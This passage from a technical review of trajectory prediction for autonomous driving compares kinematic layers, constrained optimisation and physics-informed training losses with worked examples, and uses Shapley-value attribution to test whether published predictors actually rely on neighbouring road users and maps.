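To see how much real motion each model excludes, Baden and colleagues tried to reproduce the recorded paths in Argoverse 2. At each step, an algorithm picked the permitted controls that came closest to the next recorded position. For pedestrians, the single integrator reproduced every path exactly, and the double integrator had an average error of 0.2 mm. The unicycle was off by 0.52 m on average and 1.14 m at the end. This rules out the unicycle but doesn't show which of the other two is better. They chose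 the double integrator because, unlike the single integrator, it excludes impossible changes of speed.

Their limits for pedestrians are generous, allowing accelerations of up to 8 m/s² and speeds of up to 10 m/s. Baden derived them partly from Usain Bolt's world-record 100 m, in which his acceleration peaked at about 9.5 m/s². Under these limits, P could go from standing still to 4 m into the road in one second. If the planner had to avoid every position P could reach, it could hardly drive past a pavement, so the planner still depends on the network's probabilities.

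### Impossible paths in the recordings

When Baden and colleagues applied their limits to Argoverse 2, many of the recorded paths failed. HPTR, the predictor on which TPK builds, failed much more often:

| Paths | Steps beyond a limit | Paths with excessive acceleration | Paths with excessive curvature | Paths with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9.3% | 11.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Forecast by HPTR | 17.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 88.0% |
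| Forecast by TPK | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tracking errors can make the recorded motion of real cars look physically impossible. Some recorded accelerations reach 202 m/s², which can only come from such errors, but much smaller errors are enough to fail the test. If a car moves at constant speed and one recorded position is off by 4 cm, calculating acceleration from positions 0.1 s apart gives 8 m/s².

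The 88 per cent figure overstates the problem, because a forecast has 60 steps and a wobble of a few centimetres in one of them makes the whole path count as infeasible. Such a wobble hardly matters to a planner that needs only rough positions, but it does matter to one that derives speeds and headings from them. Baden and colleagues suggest that HPTR learned to copy the noise in the recordings. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excessive acceleration was about five times as common in its forecasts as in the recorded paths. A network that outputs coordinates without a motion equation may well add some wobble of its own.

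Over 40 per cent of cyclists' recorded steps exceeded the curvature limit of 0.3 per metre, and Baden asks whether that limit is too strict for them. If it is, the layer prevents the model from predicting some turns that cyclists really make.

### The cost in accuracy

The fairest comparison is between two versions of HPTR, one with kinematic layers and one without, that Baden trained for equally long with the same loss. The last column gives the average error from the reproduction test, which used the double integrator for pedestrians and the unicycle for the others.

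| Target agents | minADE without the layers (m) | minADE with them (m) | Reproduction error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Vehicles | 0.96 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Pedestrians | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Cyclists | 1.07 | 1.46 | 0.86 |

Baden and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the recordings. A model that obeys the limits cannot match a recorded path that breaks them, so they treat the reproduction error as the lowest error such a model could achieve. That claim is too strong. The algorithm looked only one step ahead and, as Baden acknowledges, didn't always find the best controls, so other controls could come closer to the recorded path.

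The double integrator could reproduce the pedestrians' paths almost perfectly, but the prediction error for pedestrians still rose by 5 cm, so something other than infeasible recordings must have caused the increase. Okanovic and colleagues mention that motion models inside a network can make training harder, which could explain it.

The final TPK model, which also has the interaction rule and trained for twice as long, reached a minADE of 0.90 m. The official version of HPTR achieved 0.69 m, but it trained for 75 passes through the data instead of 30 and used a loss based on negative log-likelihood. TPK could not use that loss directly because its network predicts controls, while the loss requires a probability density over positions. Obtaining that density would require working out how uncertainty about each acceleration spreads to all the later positions. These results don't show how much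 the layer would reduce accuracy after equally long training with the better loss.

Designers have continued to use such layers. *X-TRACK* (2025) combines one with a newer type of recurrent network. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network blends the left and right road boundaries into a path and predicts an acceleration for each step, limited by the same squashing function. A fixed rule called pure pursuit then steers the car along the path by repeatedly aiming at a point a set distance ahead, with a limit on curvature. A person can inspect the intended path and the accelerations separately, whereas a kinematic layer's steering angles are hard to picture until the layer has integrated them.

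### Physics as advice

A network can also use a motion model without being constrained by it. *Great GATsBi* (2025), a predictor for cyclists, calculates four simple forecasts, based on constant velocity, constant acceleration, the bicycle equations and a Kalman filter. Separate LSTMs turn these forecasts into embeddings, which the rest of the network uses alongside its other information. As in other predictors that mix physical and learned features, the network can correct a poor physical forecast, but nothing guarantees that the final path is physically possible.

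Learned Kalman filters lie in between. A Kalman filter combines two estimates of a position and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. Suppose one estimate of A's position is 23 m with a variance of 4, and the other is 21 m with a variance of 1. The filter moves the first estimate 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 of the way towards the second, to 21.4 m. The 0.8 is easy to interpret because it is the weight given to the second estimate, with the remaining 0.2 given to the first.

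Ju, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Kalman Neural Networks for Trajectory Prediction*, end their model with a Kalman filter. One layer predicts accelerations from the interactions between road users, and a vehicle motion equation turns them into paths. The filter then combines these paths with others based on the vehicles' own dynamics. Okanovic and colleagues count this model among the methods that enforce a motion model. However, the vehicle equation is applied before the filter, and the filter assumes simpler, linear motion. Unless something also limits the filter's corrections, the combined path could still require an impossible acceleration.

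### Constraints by optimisation

Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, restrict the output without any motion equation. Their method, ProMo-CoOp, builds each forecast as a weighted average of paths from the training data:

ŝₜ = Σᵢ wᵢsₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the position at time t on the i-th training path. If one path ends at 20 m and another at 24 m, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a forecast that ends at 21 m. Whatever the weights, the forecast stays within the range that the training paths span, called their convex hull.

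The method first sorts the training paths into 12 clusters, or modes, and estimates the probability that each path belongs to each mode. To forecast one mode, a solver searches for path weights that make the weighted average of the paths also match the target agent's observed track. The objective penalizes any mismatch and adds a penalty of wᵢ / (pᵢ + δ) for each path, where pᵢ is the path's probability of belonging to the mode and δ is a small constant. Giving full weight to a path with a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 1.1, compared with about 20 for a path with a probability of 0.05. The convex hull is the only hard constraint, while the matches with the observed track and the mode are soft constraints.

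An average of drivable paths is not always drivable. Averaging a left U-turn and a right U-turn from the same starting point with equal weights cancels the sideways movements, leaving a path on which the car drives forward, stops and reverses along its own track. The penalties make such a blend unlikely but do not prevent it. Li and colleagues mention that the solver could also handle kinematic limits, at least in a form that keeps the problem convex, but they did not test this.

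Li and colleagues tested rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car will eventually be left of this line". Their method learns these rules from the clusters and applies them as soft constraints. On simulated driving, the mean squared error of the best of 12 forecasts was 0.36 m² without the rules, compared with 0.50 m² for the best competing method. When the researchers specified correctly whether each condition in a rule would hold, which requires knowing the future, the error fell to 0.20 m². When they relied on a network's unreliable estimates instead, the error was 0.48 m², worse than without the rules.

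Without the rules, this method can explain more than a kinematic layer. It contains no neural network, and a person can list the training paths with the largest weights. If it predicts that A will brake, the reason is that drivers with similar tracks went on to brake. But its only input is the target agent's past positions, so B and P cannot affect the forecast.

### The same controls for different reasons

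In a predictor with a kinematic layer, the network might give vehicle A an acceleration of −2 m/s² for three seconds. The layer's fixed equation gives this number its physical meaning, as in Neumeier and colleagues' decoder. It also makes speeds and headings agree with the predicted positions. HPTR predicts speeds and headings separately from positions, and Baden points out that it could in principle forecast a car moving forward with a speed of zero and a heading that points backwards.

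Still, the acceleration of −2 m/s² adds little to what the path already shows, because it can be calculated from A's predicted positions of 9, 16 and 21 m after one, two and three seconds. The reproduction test likewise recovered controls from recorded positions. Besides making speeds and headings consistent, a built-in motion model mainly lets people know in advance which paths the predictor can never produce.

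Neither the limits nor the controls explain why the network predicted braking. The layer turns an output of −2 m/s² into the same path whether the network produced it because of B, because of P, or because most cars in its training data braked at that spot.

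## Priors in the training loss

Designers can put a prior in the training loss by adding a penalty for forecasts that break some rule, such as leaving the road. Training then reduces the penalty along with the prediction error. Once training ends, the penalty affects forecasts only through the network's weights, whereas a kinematic layer restricts every forecast for as long as the predictor is in use.

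### The weighted sum

Okanovic and colleagues give the usual form of such a loss as

L = λL_data + (1 − λ)L_prior.

L_data measures how far the forecast is from the recorded path, L_prior measures how badly the forecast breaks the rule, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose car A cut a corner in the recording and ended up 0.5 m beyond the edge of the road. Let y be the predicted distance beyond the edge. If both terms use squared distances, the data loss is (y − 0.5)² and the penalty is y², or zero if the forecast stays on the road. If the data loss has weight λ and the penalty has weight 1 − λ, the total is lowest at y = 0.5λ. With λ = 0.7, this forecast is still 0.35 m off the road. The penalty is a soft constraint because it pulls the forecast towards the road without forcing it back on.

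With λ = 1, the penalty disappears and the network learns only from the recordings. At λ = 0, the result depends on the prior. If the prior is a formula that gives an acceleration for every situation, the network learns to copy it, and a person could read the formula instead of interpreting the network. If the prior only requires cars to stay on the road, any path on the road satisfies it equally well, including one in which A stops permanently.

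Choosing λ is difficult. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*, tuned the weight of a physics term in a model of traffic density and speed on a road in Utah. The relative error for density stayed at about 0.63 as they raised the weight from 1 to 10,000, with the data weight fixed at 100. The error for speed was 0.20 at a weight of 500, 0.47 at 800 and 0.21 at 900, with a very large spread between runs at 800. They suspect that the sensor readings were too coarse for the physics term to help.

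A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose training could produce three models, with data losses of 1, 6 and 9 and penalties of 9, 6 and 1. The middle model's weighted loss is 6 for every λ, while at least one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 5 or less. No λ therefore selects the middle model, even though neither of the others has both a lower data loss and a lower penalty.

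Lei and colleagues tried methods that avoid the weighted sum by searching, at each training step, for a change that reduces both losses. These methods clearly beat the weighted sum on a car-following model. On the traffic-flow model they did about as well, except for one variant whose speed error was 0.23 instead of 0.20. This result is consistent with the paper's theoretical guarantee that such methods do at least as well as a weighted sum, because the guarantee covers the solutions they can reach, not necessarily the ones they find in training. Without a weight, developers also have no number showing how much they cared about the rule.

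### Staying on the road

The penalty of Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, is, for each predicted point,

max(φ + m, 0),

where φ is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, counted as negative on the road, and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 1 m, a point 2 m inside the edge costs nothing, a point 0.5 m inside costs 0.5, and a point 1 m outside costs 2.

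Adding this penalty to Wayformer, a transformer-based predictor, reduced its off-road score on nuScenes from 2.73 to 1.58, while minADE hardly changed (1.08 and 1.07 m). On Argoverse 2, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.28 and minADE stayed at 0.87 m. The score depends on distance, so a lower score could mean that fewer forecasts left the road or that the same number left it by less.

A car's centre can be on the road while its wheels are not. In *Ellipse Loss for Scene-Compliant Motion Prediction*, Cui, Shajari and colleagues (2020) therefore place an ellipse over each predicted position, aligned with the car's heading and just large enough to contain the car. The penalty adds up the height of a bell-shaped surface inside the ellipse over any non-drivable ground. Because the predictor also estimates each car's size, training could reduce the penalty by underestimating that size. To prevent this,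 the researchers stop the penalty from influencing the size estimates.

Experiments with the loss used ATG4D, a dataset of 5,500 driving scenarios from North American cities. The baseline was MultiXNet, a network that detects vehicles in lidar data and predicts their paths. The table gives results for forecasts three seconds ahead. A forecast counts as off-road only if the real car was on the road at that moment.

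| Training loss | Error (m) | Centre off road | Any corner off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXNet's own | 0.836 | 0.094% | 0.850% |
| Errors of off-road forecasts count five times | 0.837 | 0.086% | 0.853% |
| Ellipse loss | 0.846 | 0.043% | 0.485% |
| Ellipse twice as long and wide | 0.899 | 0.033% | 0.348% |
| No ellipse, surface extends indefinitely | 1.719 | 0.017% | 0.139% |

The ellipse loss removed over 40 per cent of the corner violations and increased the error by 1 cm. The last row shows why a violation rate means little without the error. Without the ellipse to limit its reach, the penalty kept pushing predicted positions away from the edge even when they were already on the road. That model had the fewest violations, but its forecasts drifted towards the middle of the road and its error doubled.

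Cui and colleagues multiplied the ellipse loss by 0.03 and added it to the unscaled ordinary loss. They chose this weight by testing which value worked best. The two terms are in different units, so the weight does not measure how much the road rule contributes to the forecast.

### Following the lane's direction

A forecast can stay on the road but go the wrong way. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (Greer, Deo and Trivedi, 2020) shows three scenes in which an off-road penalty moved paths closer to the road but into oncoming traffic. The paper's lane-heading penalty compares the direction of each short segment of the forecast path with that of the nearest lane. It ignores differences of up to 45°, to allow for lane changes, and all differences inside junctions, where lanes cross. A car that moves 3.5 m sideways over 30 m of road turns by only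 about 7°, so the 45° limit is generous, and in practice the penalty mostly targets paths that cut across lanes or run against them.

The same calculation gives a measure of violations called the off-yaw rate. Despite its name, it is an average angle in radians, not a share of forecasts.

Greer and colleagues added the penalty to MTP, a network that outputs 15 possible paths, and tested it on nuScenes with six-second predictions. The average error of the most probable path fell from 4.59 to 4.16 m, and the off-road rate fell from 0.11 to 0.10, but the off-yaw rate rose from 0.114 to 0.124. The off-yaw rate fell (from 0.110 to 0.097) only when they excluded scenes in which the real car went through a junction or off the edge of the map image.

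They blame the exemption for junctions. A bad path with many points inside a junction incurs no penalty there, so it can score better than a good path that has already left the junction. On its own, the overall figure suggests that the penalty failed and the second figure suggests that it worked, so readers need to know how the measure handles junctions to interpret either.

Greer and colleagues also trained MTP with an off-road penalty, and its off-road rate rose from 0.11 to 0.13. Including a rule in the loss is therefore no evidence that the model follows it better. Showing that requires measuring violations with and without the penalty.

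### Losses without a rule to break

MTP's main loss builds in the knowledge that traffic can continue in several distinct ways, of which only one will happen. During training, it finds the mode m* that came closest to the recorded path and computes

L = −log p(m*) + d(m*),

where p(m*) is the probability the network gave that mode, and d(m*) is its distance from the recorded path. In the opening example, A brakes, and the braking mode has a probability of 0.7 and an average error of 1 m. The loss is then 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. If the model had given braking a probability of only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30 + 1 = 3.30.

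Training moves only the braking mode closer to the recording. It lowers the probability of the constant-speed mode but leaves its path unchanged, so the predictor still represents the possibility of A continuing, even though A braked this time. It is therefore reasonable to treat the modes as alternatives instead of scattered guesses around one answer. However, training doesn't give any mode a fixed meaning, so the output that represents braking in this scene could represent a left turn in the next.

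Rahimi and Alahi point out that because this loss adjusts only the winning mode, it does not correct a losing mode that runs through a building. For this reason, both they and Greer and colleagues apply their penalties to every mode.

An auxiliary task gives the network a second thing to learn. VectorNet, for example, also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the scene. Okanovic and colleagues write the combined loss for this kind of task as L_traj + αL_node, where L_node is the reconstruction error and α its weight. If training hides the features of B's track, the network has to infer them from the lanes and the other road users, including A. This should encourage it to learn how the parts of a scene depend on one another.

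Okanovic and colleagues say the auxiliary loss alone is too uninformative to count as an explanation, though they think it adds some insight when the network is also a graph. An accurate reconstruction shows that the embeddings contain information about how B relates to its surroundings, but the decoder that forecasts A's path may not use it. The network might infer B's presence from A's deceleration, and still forecast A's path by extending that deceleration.

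### A time gap that people can read

Some physics losses contain quantities that training can fit and a person can then check. Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, trained networks to predict how a driver accelerates behind another car. One of their priors was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an established formula for car-following:

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/h)²],

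s* = s₀ + vT₀ + vΔv / (2√(a_max b)).

Here v is the driver's speed, h is the gap to the car in front and Δv is the closing speed. The driver's parameters are a desired speed v₀, a minimum gap s₀, a desired time gap T₀, a maximum acceleration a_max and a comfortable deceleration b. The formula compares the actual gap h with the desired gap s*.

When A is 25 m behind B and closing at 5 m/s, the values that Mo and colleagues used in their simulations (30 m/s, 2 m, 1.5 s, 0.73 m/s² and 1.63 m/s²) give a desired gap of about 40 m, and the formula gives a braking rate of 1.1 m/s² for A. If the desired time gap were 0.5 s instead of 1.5 s, A would brake at only 0.3 m/s². The formula doesn't include the pedestrian P.

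The data loss compares the network's accelerations with recorded ones. The physics loss compares them with the accelerations the formula gives, and can do so in situations that were never recorded. When the training data came from a simulation that itself used the IDM, the physics loss reduced the mean squared error by an average of 16.8 per cent in emergency braking and 1.3 per cent in steady cruising. The best weight for the physics loss was high when data were scarce and fell to zero as data became plentiful. With enough data, tuning for accuracy alone may therefore remove the prior meant to make the model understandable.

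Mo and colleagues also trained the network and the driver values together. On simulated data with a true time gap of 1.5 s, the fitted gap was 1.71 s with 20 training examples and 1.59 s with 400. The true gap is unknown for NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings, where the fitted gap was 0.74 s with 5 examples, 0.61 s with 25 and 0.50 s with 100.

They conclude that the values are realistic and beginning to converge. However, the time gap was still falling, and the fitted maximum acceleration had doubled to 0.43 m/s². A driver with that limit would need at least 23 seconds to reach 10 m/s from a standstill. This parameter has an advantage over an ordinary network weight because anyone who knows how cars accelerate can see that something is wrong with its value.

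The time gap, T₀, is harder to interpret. Training adjusts it only through the physics loss, which compares the formula with the network. T₀ is therefore the time gap at which the formula best matches the network, and the smaller the remaining difference, the better it describes the network. After training, the network makes its predictions without the formula. Changing T₀ from 0.5 to 1.5 s would therefore leave every forecast the same, whereas changing the acceleration in a kinematic layer directly moves the predicted path. Testing whether the network keeps a half-second gap would require varying the distance to the car in front and measuring how the network's predicted acceleration responds.

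### Two models that stay on the road

Suppose two predictors are trained with the same off-road penalty, and each forecasts the target agent leaving the road in 10 of 1,000 test scenes. The first uses the map to fit its forecast to the road. The second does not use the map and continues the target's past motion, including any turn already begun. Its forecasts usually stay on the road because drivers usually do. If the two predictors also have the same average error and the same average penalty, their losses are equal for every value of the penalty weight λ.

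If the straight road ahead of A is replaced by a left-hand bend with a radius of 40 m, but A's track stays the same, the first model's forecast follows the bend. The second model's forecast is still straight ahead at 10 m/s. After three seconds, it puts A 30 m ahead, which is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m from the centre of the bend and so 10 m outside the middle of A's lane. If the edge of the road is 3.5 m from the middle of the lane, the forecast crosses it after about 17 m.

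Like minADE, the penalty evaluates only a model's forecasts, so it couldn't distinguish the two models. Although the developers' code uses the map to locate the road and score each path, nothing requires the network to use the map when it predicts those paths.

The ten failures might help distinguish the two models before anyone changes a map. The first model would fail where the map is wrong or hard to interpret, while the second would tend to fail where a straight road is about to bend and the driver hasn't started to turn. A violation rate doesn't show this difference, so developers should publish the failed scenes along with the percentage.

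Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Rahimi and Alahi report that their losses cut off-road errors by 47 per cent on ordinary scenes and by 37 per cent on scenes with artificial turns added. A network that had only learned to continue past motion would hardly have improved on the scenes with added turns, so the losses seem to have taught the models something about using the map, though they helped less on unfamiliar roads.

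### Outside the training data

Training reduces the average penalty over all training scenes, so a rare kind of scene hardly affects the loss. For example, if scenes are weighted equally, the penalty is the forecast error in metres, and one scene in 10,000 has an unusual junction, a 5-metre error there adds 0.0005 to the average. Reducing the error in all the other scenes by one millimetre would improve the loss about twice as much as eliminating the error at the junction. A kind of scene that never occurs in training adds nothing to the loss, so the network's behaviour there depends on whatever method it learned from other scenes.

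Okanovic and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that physics losses could help predictors handle cases missing from the recordings. There is good reason for this, since many penalties don't need a recorded future. Developers can apply an off-road penalty to an invented road, just as Mo and colleagues applied theirs to invented traffic situations. Training on altered maps would also put the second model at a disadvantage, because continuing past motion would no longer keep its forecasts on the road. Such training widens the range of scenes in which the network is penalized for breaking the rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule outside that range.

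### Rules with exceptions

The main argument for soft constraints is that people break the rules of the road, often for good reasons. In the opening scene, A might overtake B. On a two-way road, this takes A into the oncoming lane, where its direction differs from the lane's by 180°. Greer and colleagues' penalty is then at its maximum, although the manoeuvre may be legal. Because the constraint is soft, a network trained on enough examples of overtaking can still learn to predict it. Rahimi and Alahi's version is less strict, since it may compare a path with a lane slightly further away if the direction fits better.

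The network can break the rule wherever doing so reduces the data loss by more than it adds in penalties, whether the cause is a justified exception, such as a parked lorry in A's lane, or noise in the recordings. The penalty also makes the network underestimate violations that do happen. Wrong-way drivers, for example, are rare in the recordings, so there is little data to outweigh the penalty. Greer and colleagues argue that no mode should ever show a car driving against its lane, which is sensible for a planner choosing its own path but not for forecasting other drivers.

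Designers can instead write the exceptions into the loss, where anyone can read and dispute them. Greer and colleagues did this for junctions. Cui and colleagues removed the penalty whenever the real car was off the road, for example when it had parked at the roadside. But that exception depends on where the car actually went, which is known only in training. Once deployed, the network has to judge from the scene whether a car is about to leave the road, and the loss doesn't show which features it uses.

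## Measuring which inputs a prediction depends on

Two predictors can have the same training loss even if one uses the map and the other ignores it. Removing the map from their input would distinguish them, because only the first predictor's forecasts would change. Attribution methods use such experiments to score each input. The simplest score is how much the prediction changes when one input is removed. This score fails in the opening scene if either the slow car B or the pedestrian P is enough to make the model predict that A will brake, because removing only one of them leaves that prediction unchanged. Shapley values address this by testing each input's effect alongside every possible subset of the others.

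### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had won them together. In a predictor, the inputs are the players. Suppose a model receives A's history and one neighbour's track, and an engineer measures its error with each combination:

| Inputs | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 m |
| History alone | 2 m |
| Neighbour alone | 6 m |
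| Both | 1 m |

If the engineer adds the history first, the error falls by 4 m, from 6 to 2. If the neighbour is already included, adding the history reduces the error by 5 m, from 6 to 1. The history's Shapley value is the average of these reductions, 4.5 m. Adding the neighbour first leaves the error unchanged and adding it second reduces the error by 1 m, so its value is 0.5 m. The two values add up to 5 m, the total reduction from 6 to 1.

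With n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(S ∪ {i}) ].

S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the error when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, as in the example. A positive value means the input made the forecast more accurate.

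Testing every combination of inputs takes 1,024 runs of the model for ten inputs and almost 17 million for 24. Researchers therefore usually draw some random orders, add the inputs one by one in each order, and average the changes each input causes.

### What to explain, and how to remove an input

The quantity v can be the forecast itself instead of the error, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose A ends up at 21 m, and the model predicts 23 m without P and 19 m with P. P has moved the forecast by 4 m, but the error is 2 m either way, so an attribution of the error gives P no credit. Attributing the forecast shows whether P influenced it. Attributing the error shows whether the model has learned anything useful from pedestrians, but it requires knowing what A did next, so it works only on recordings.

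Removing an input also takes some care, because most networks require a number in every slot. Zeros would be a poor replacement for a neighbour's position in agent-centred coordinates, because (0, 0) is the target agent's position. An engineer can instead substitute a random road user from another recording, though that road user might also affect the forecast.

Most interaction encoders contain a graph, so Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting the edge between it and the target, as if the neighbour had never been in the scene. They couldn't delete the target, so they replaced its history with a stationary track. The history's score therefore depends on how the target was moving. For car A at 10 m/s, the stationary track is very different from the real history, and the error will probably rise a lot. For P, who is standing at the kerb, the two are the same, so the score is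 zero however much the model relies on P's history.

### Predictors that ignored their neighbours

Makansi and colleagues analysed three published predictors, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet, along with their own variant, Trajectron++Edge. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type, such as pedestrians, before connecting them to the target, while the variant gives each neighbour its own edge and has a deeper history encoder. The researchers attributed each model's error to its inputs. They measured error by negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the models that output a probability distribution and by minADE for PECNet, which only produces samples.

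A dataset contains different neighbours in every scene, so it makes no sense to average the score of "neighbour 3" over all of them. Makansi and colleagues therefore took the highest neighbour score in each scene and averaged these maxima over the scenes. They call the result the social interaction score:

φ_social = average over scenes of maxⱼ φⱼ.

If the neighbours' values are 0.5 and −0.2 in one scene and 0.1 and 0 in another, the score is the average of the two maximums, (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. The score uses the maximum because usually only a few neighbours affect what someone does. However, this discards the −0.2, which came from a neighbour that made the forecast worse. The score also tends to be above zero when the values are only noise, since the largest of several random numbers around zero is usually positive.

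The score therefore needs a baseline. Makansi and colleagues added a random agent to the scene, taken from another scene or another time, and calculated its Shapley value. If a model makes good use of neighbours, real neighbours should score clearly higher than the random agent.

On the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the target's own past had the largest score. The social interaction score was close to zero and almost the same as the random agent's. Removing all the neighbours at once had hardly any effect on minADE either:

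| Model | Data | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH/UCY | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH/UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone (pixels) | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
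| Trajectron++Edge | Basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball data come from SportVU, which tracks the ten players and the ball in NBA games. Neighbours clearly mattered here, with a score well above the random agent's. Removing them increased the error of Trajectron++ by 36 per cent and that of the variant by 57 per cent. PECNet's average error also rose, but its final error was 17.38 with or without neighbours. PECNet predicts an end point before it combines information from neighbours, which would explain why only the rest of the path got worse.

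The averages combine scenes in which the inputs contributed differently. In one basketball scene, nearly all of the contribution came from the target's past. In another, a counter-attack, the ball and the three main players improved the forecast considerably, and the target's past contributed relatively little. One other player, who was moving in the opposite direction to the target's actual future path, received a negative score.

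The paper concludes that the models are unable to reason about interactions on the standard benchmarks. "Did not learn to" would be more accurate, because the same designs did use neighbours when the data made them useful enough for prediction. A low score alone can't show whether the recordings contain few useful interactions or the model missed those present. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a score near zero does reveal a fault in the model if we already know the neighbour had an influence.

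Averages can also hide a dependence that matters in only a few scenes. In a small exception to the general pattern, Social-STGCNN's average NLL on ETH and UCY rose from −1.05 to −0.95 when neighbours were removed, so the neighbours had slightly improved its probabilities even though minADE stayed the same.

According to the abstract, the target's past is the only feature the models used, but the analysis compared it only with neighbours. The analysis did not score road maps, so it does not show that predictors ignore them.

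### Neighbours that help and neighbours that hurt

Newer predictors depend on their neighbours more. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated Shapley values for the neighbours in five of them. QEANet and LAformer predict single agents on nuScenes, MTR and EDA do so on Waymo's recordings, and BeTop predicts two interacting agents together, also on Waymo's recordings. The researchers then measured minADE with all neighbours, with only those whose Shapley value showed that they had improved the NLL, and with none:

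| Model | All neighbours (m) | Helpful ones only (m) | None (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| LAformer | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| MTR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| EDA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| BeTop | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.22 |

Removing all neighbouring road users raised the error by 6 to 8 per cent on nuScenes and by about a quarter on Waymo's data. These effects are much larger than the near-zero ones of 2021, though some of the increase may arise because empty roads were rare in the training data. Retraining each model without neighbours would separate this effect from dependence on neighbours. There seem to be no comparable results for Argoverse 2.

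Jost and colleagues emphasise the middle column. They call the neighbours that improve a forecast "Super Agents" and the others "Confounding Agents", and argue that the harm from the second group nearly cancels the benefit from the first. When they added neighbours to QEANet's input one at a time, starting with the most helpful, its error fell at first and then rose again. The rise was steeper on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that the network had memorised irrelevant details about some neighbours.

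The description fits QEANet better than MTR or EDA, for which discarding the harmful neighbours improved minADE by less than 1 cm. The middle column also makes the models look better than they are, because the neighbours were selected using the recorded future. If every neighbour shifted the forecast in a random direction, some shifts would happen to go towards the true path, and keeping only those neighbours would reduce the error even though none of them carried any information. A real predictor doesn't know the future, so it may not be able to reach 0.96 m by choosing its neighbours better.

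Their most worrying result is that retraining a network can change which neighbours improve its forecasts. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and measured which neighbours improved each network's forecasts. The results agreed barely more often than expected by chance. When they ran a single trained network five times, its neighbours mostly kept the same roles. An attribution therefore applies only to the trained network on which it was measured. If B improves the forecast for A, an engineer can't assume that it will still do so after retraining, even with the same code and data. Neighbours that people had labelled as relevant were also only slightly more likely than others to improve MTR's forecasts.

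Jost and colleagues also tried to remedy this with a module that compresses the information about neighbours and keeps what is useful given the target's own track. It reduced MTR's error from 0.673 to 0.664 m but raised LAformer's from 0.948 to 0.985 m. They repeated the comparison between training runs for MTR, and the neighbours that helped still differed from run to run.

### Adding the map

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, extended the method of Makansi and colleagues to the map and traffic signals. They applied it to their own diffusion-based predictor on Waymo's recordings. The map scored highest, followed by traffic signals, neighbours and the target's history. To explain the history's surprisingly low score, they argue that it adds little once the model has the map.

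That explanation doesn't quite work. Shapley values split the credit equally between two inputs when either would be enough, so redundancy should bring the map and the history closer together, not put them at opposite ends of the ranking. The ranking also mixes two kinds of average, because Liu and colleagues took the maximum within each scene before averaging for neighbours and signals, but averaged directly for the map and the history.

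Another of their experiments supports part of the ranking. The full model's error was 0.85 m, and it rose to 1.03 m without the neighbour component, 1.08 m without the signal component and 1.25 m without the map component. They did not report a version without history. *Snapshot* (2024), a pedestrian predictor, shows a similar difference between maps and neighbours. Leaving out the map raised its final error by about 20 cm, compared with at most 4 cm for leaving out the neighbours' positions.

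Liu and colleagues take the agreement between their ranking and human driving experience as evidence that the model has learned correctly, but this agreement mainly makes the ranking plausible. Even that is debatable, because a driver who had no sense of how fast a car had been moving would struggle to predict where it will be in three seconds.

### Equal scores for different reasons

Correlated inputs are common in traffic, since A's history often already reflects its driver's reaction to B. Shapley values divide the credit between such inputs, but the result can't show that they overlap. In each of the three cases below, the history and the neighbour both get 2.5 m:

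| Case | Error with neither | With one | With both | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 6 m | 1 m | 1 m | 2.5 m | 0 m | 5 m |
| Each helps separately | 6 m | 3.5 m | 1 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Only the two together help | 6 m | 6 m | 1 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 0 m |

The difference matters for planning because, if the sensors lose one of the two tracks, the forecast stays accurate in the first case but not in the third. The last two columns distinguish the cases, so it would help if researchers who publish Shapley values also published the errors for at least some of the combinations.

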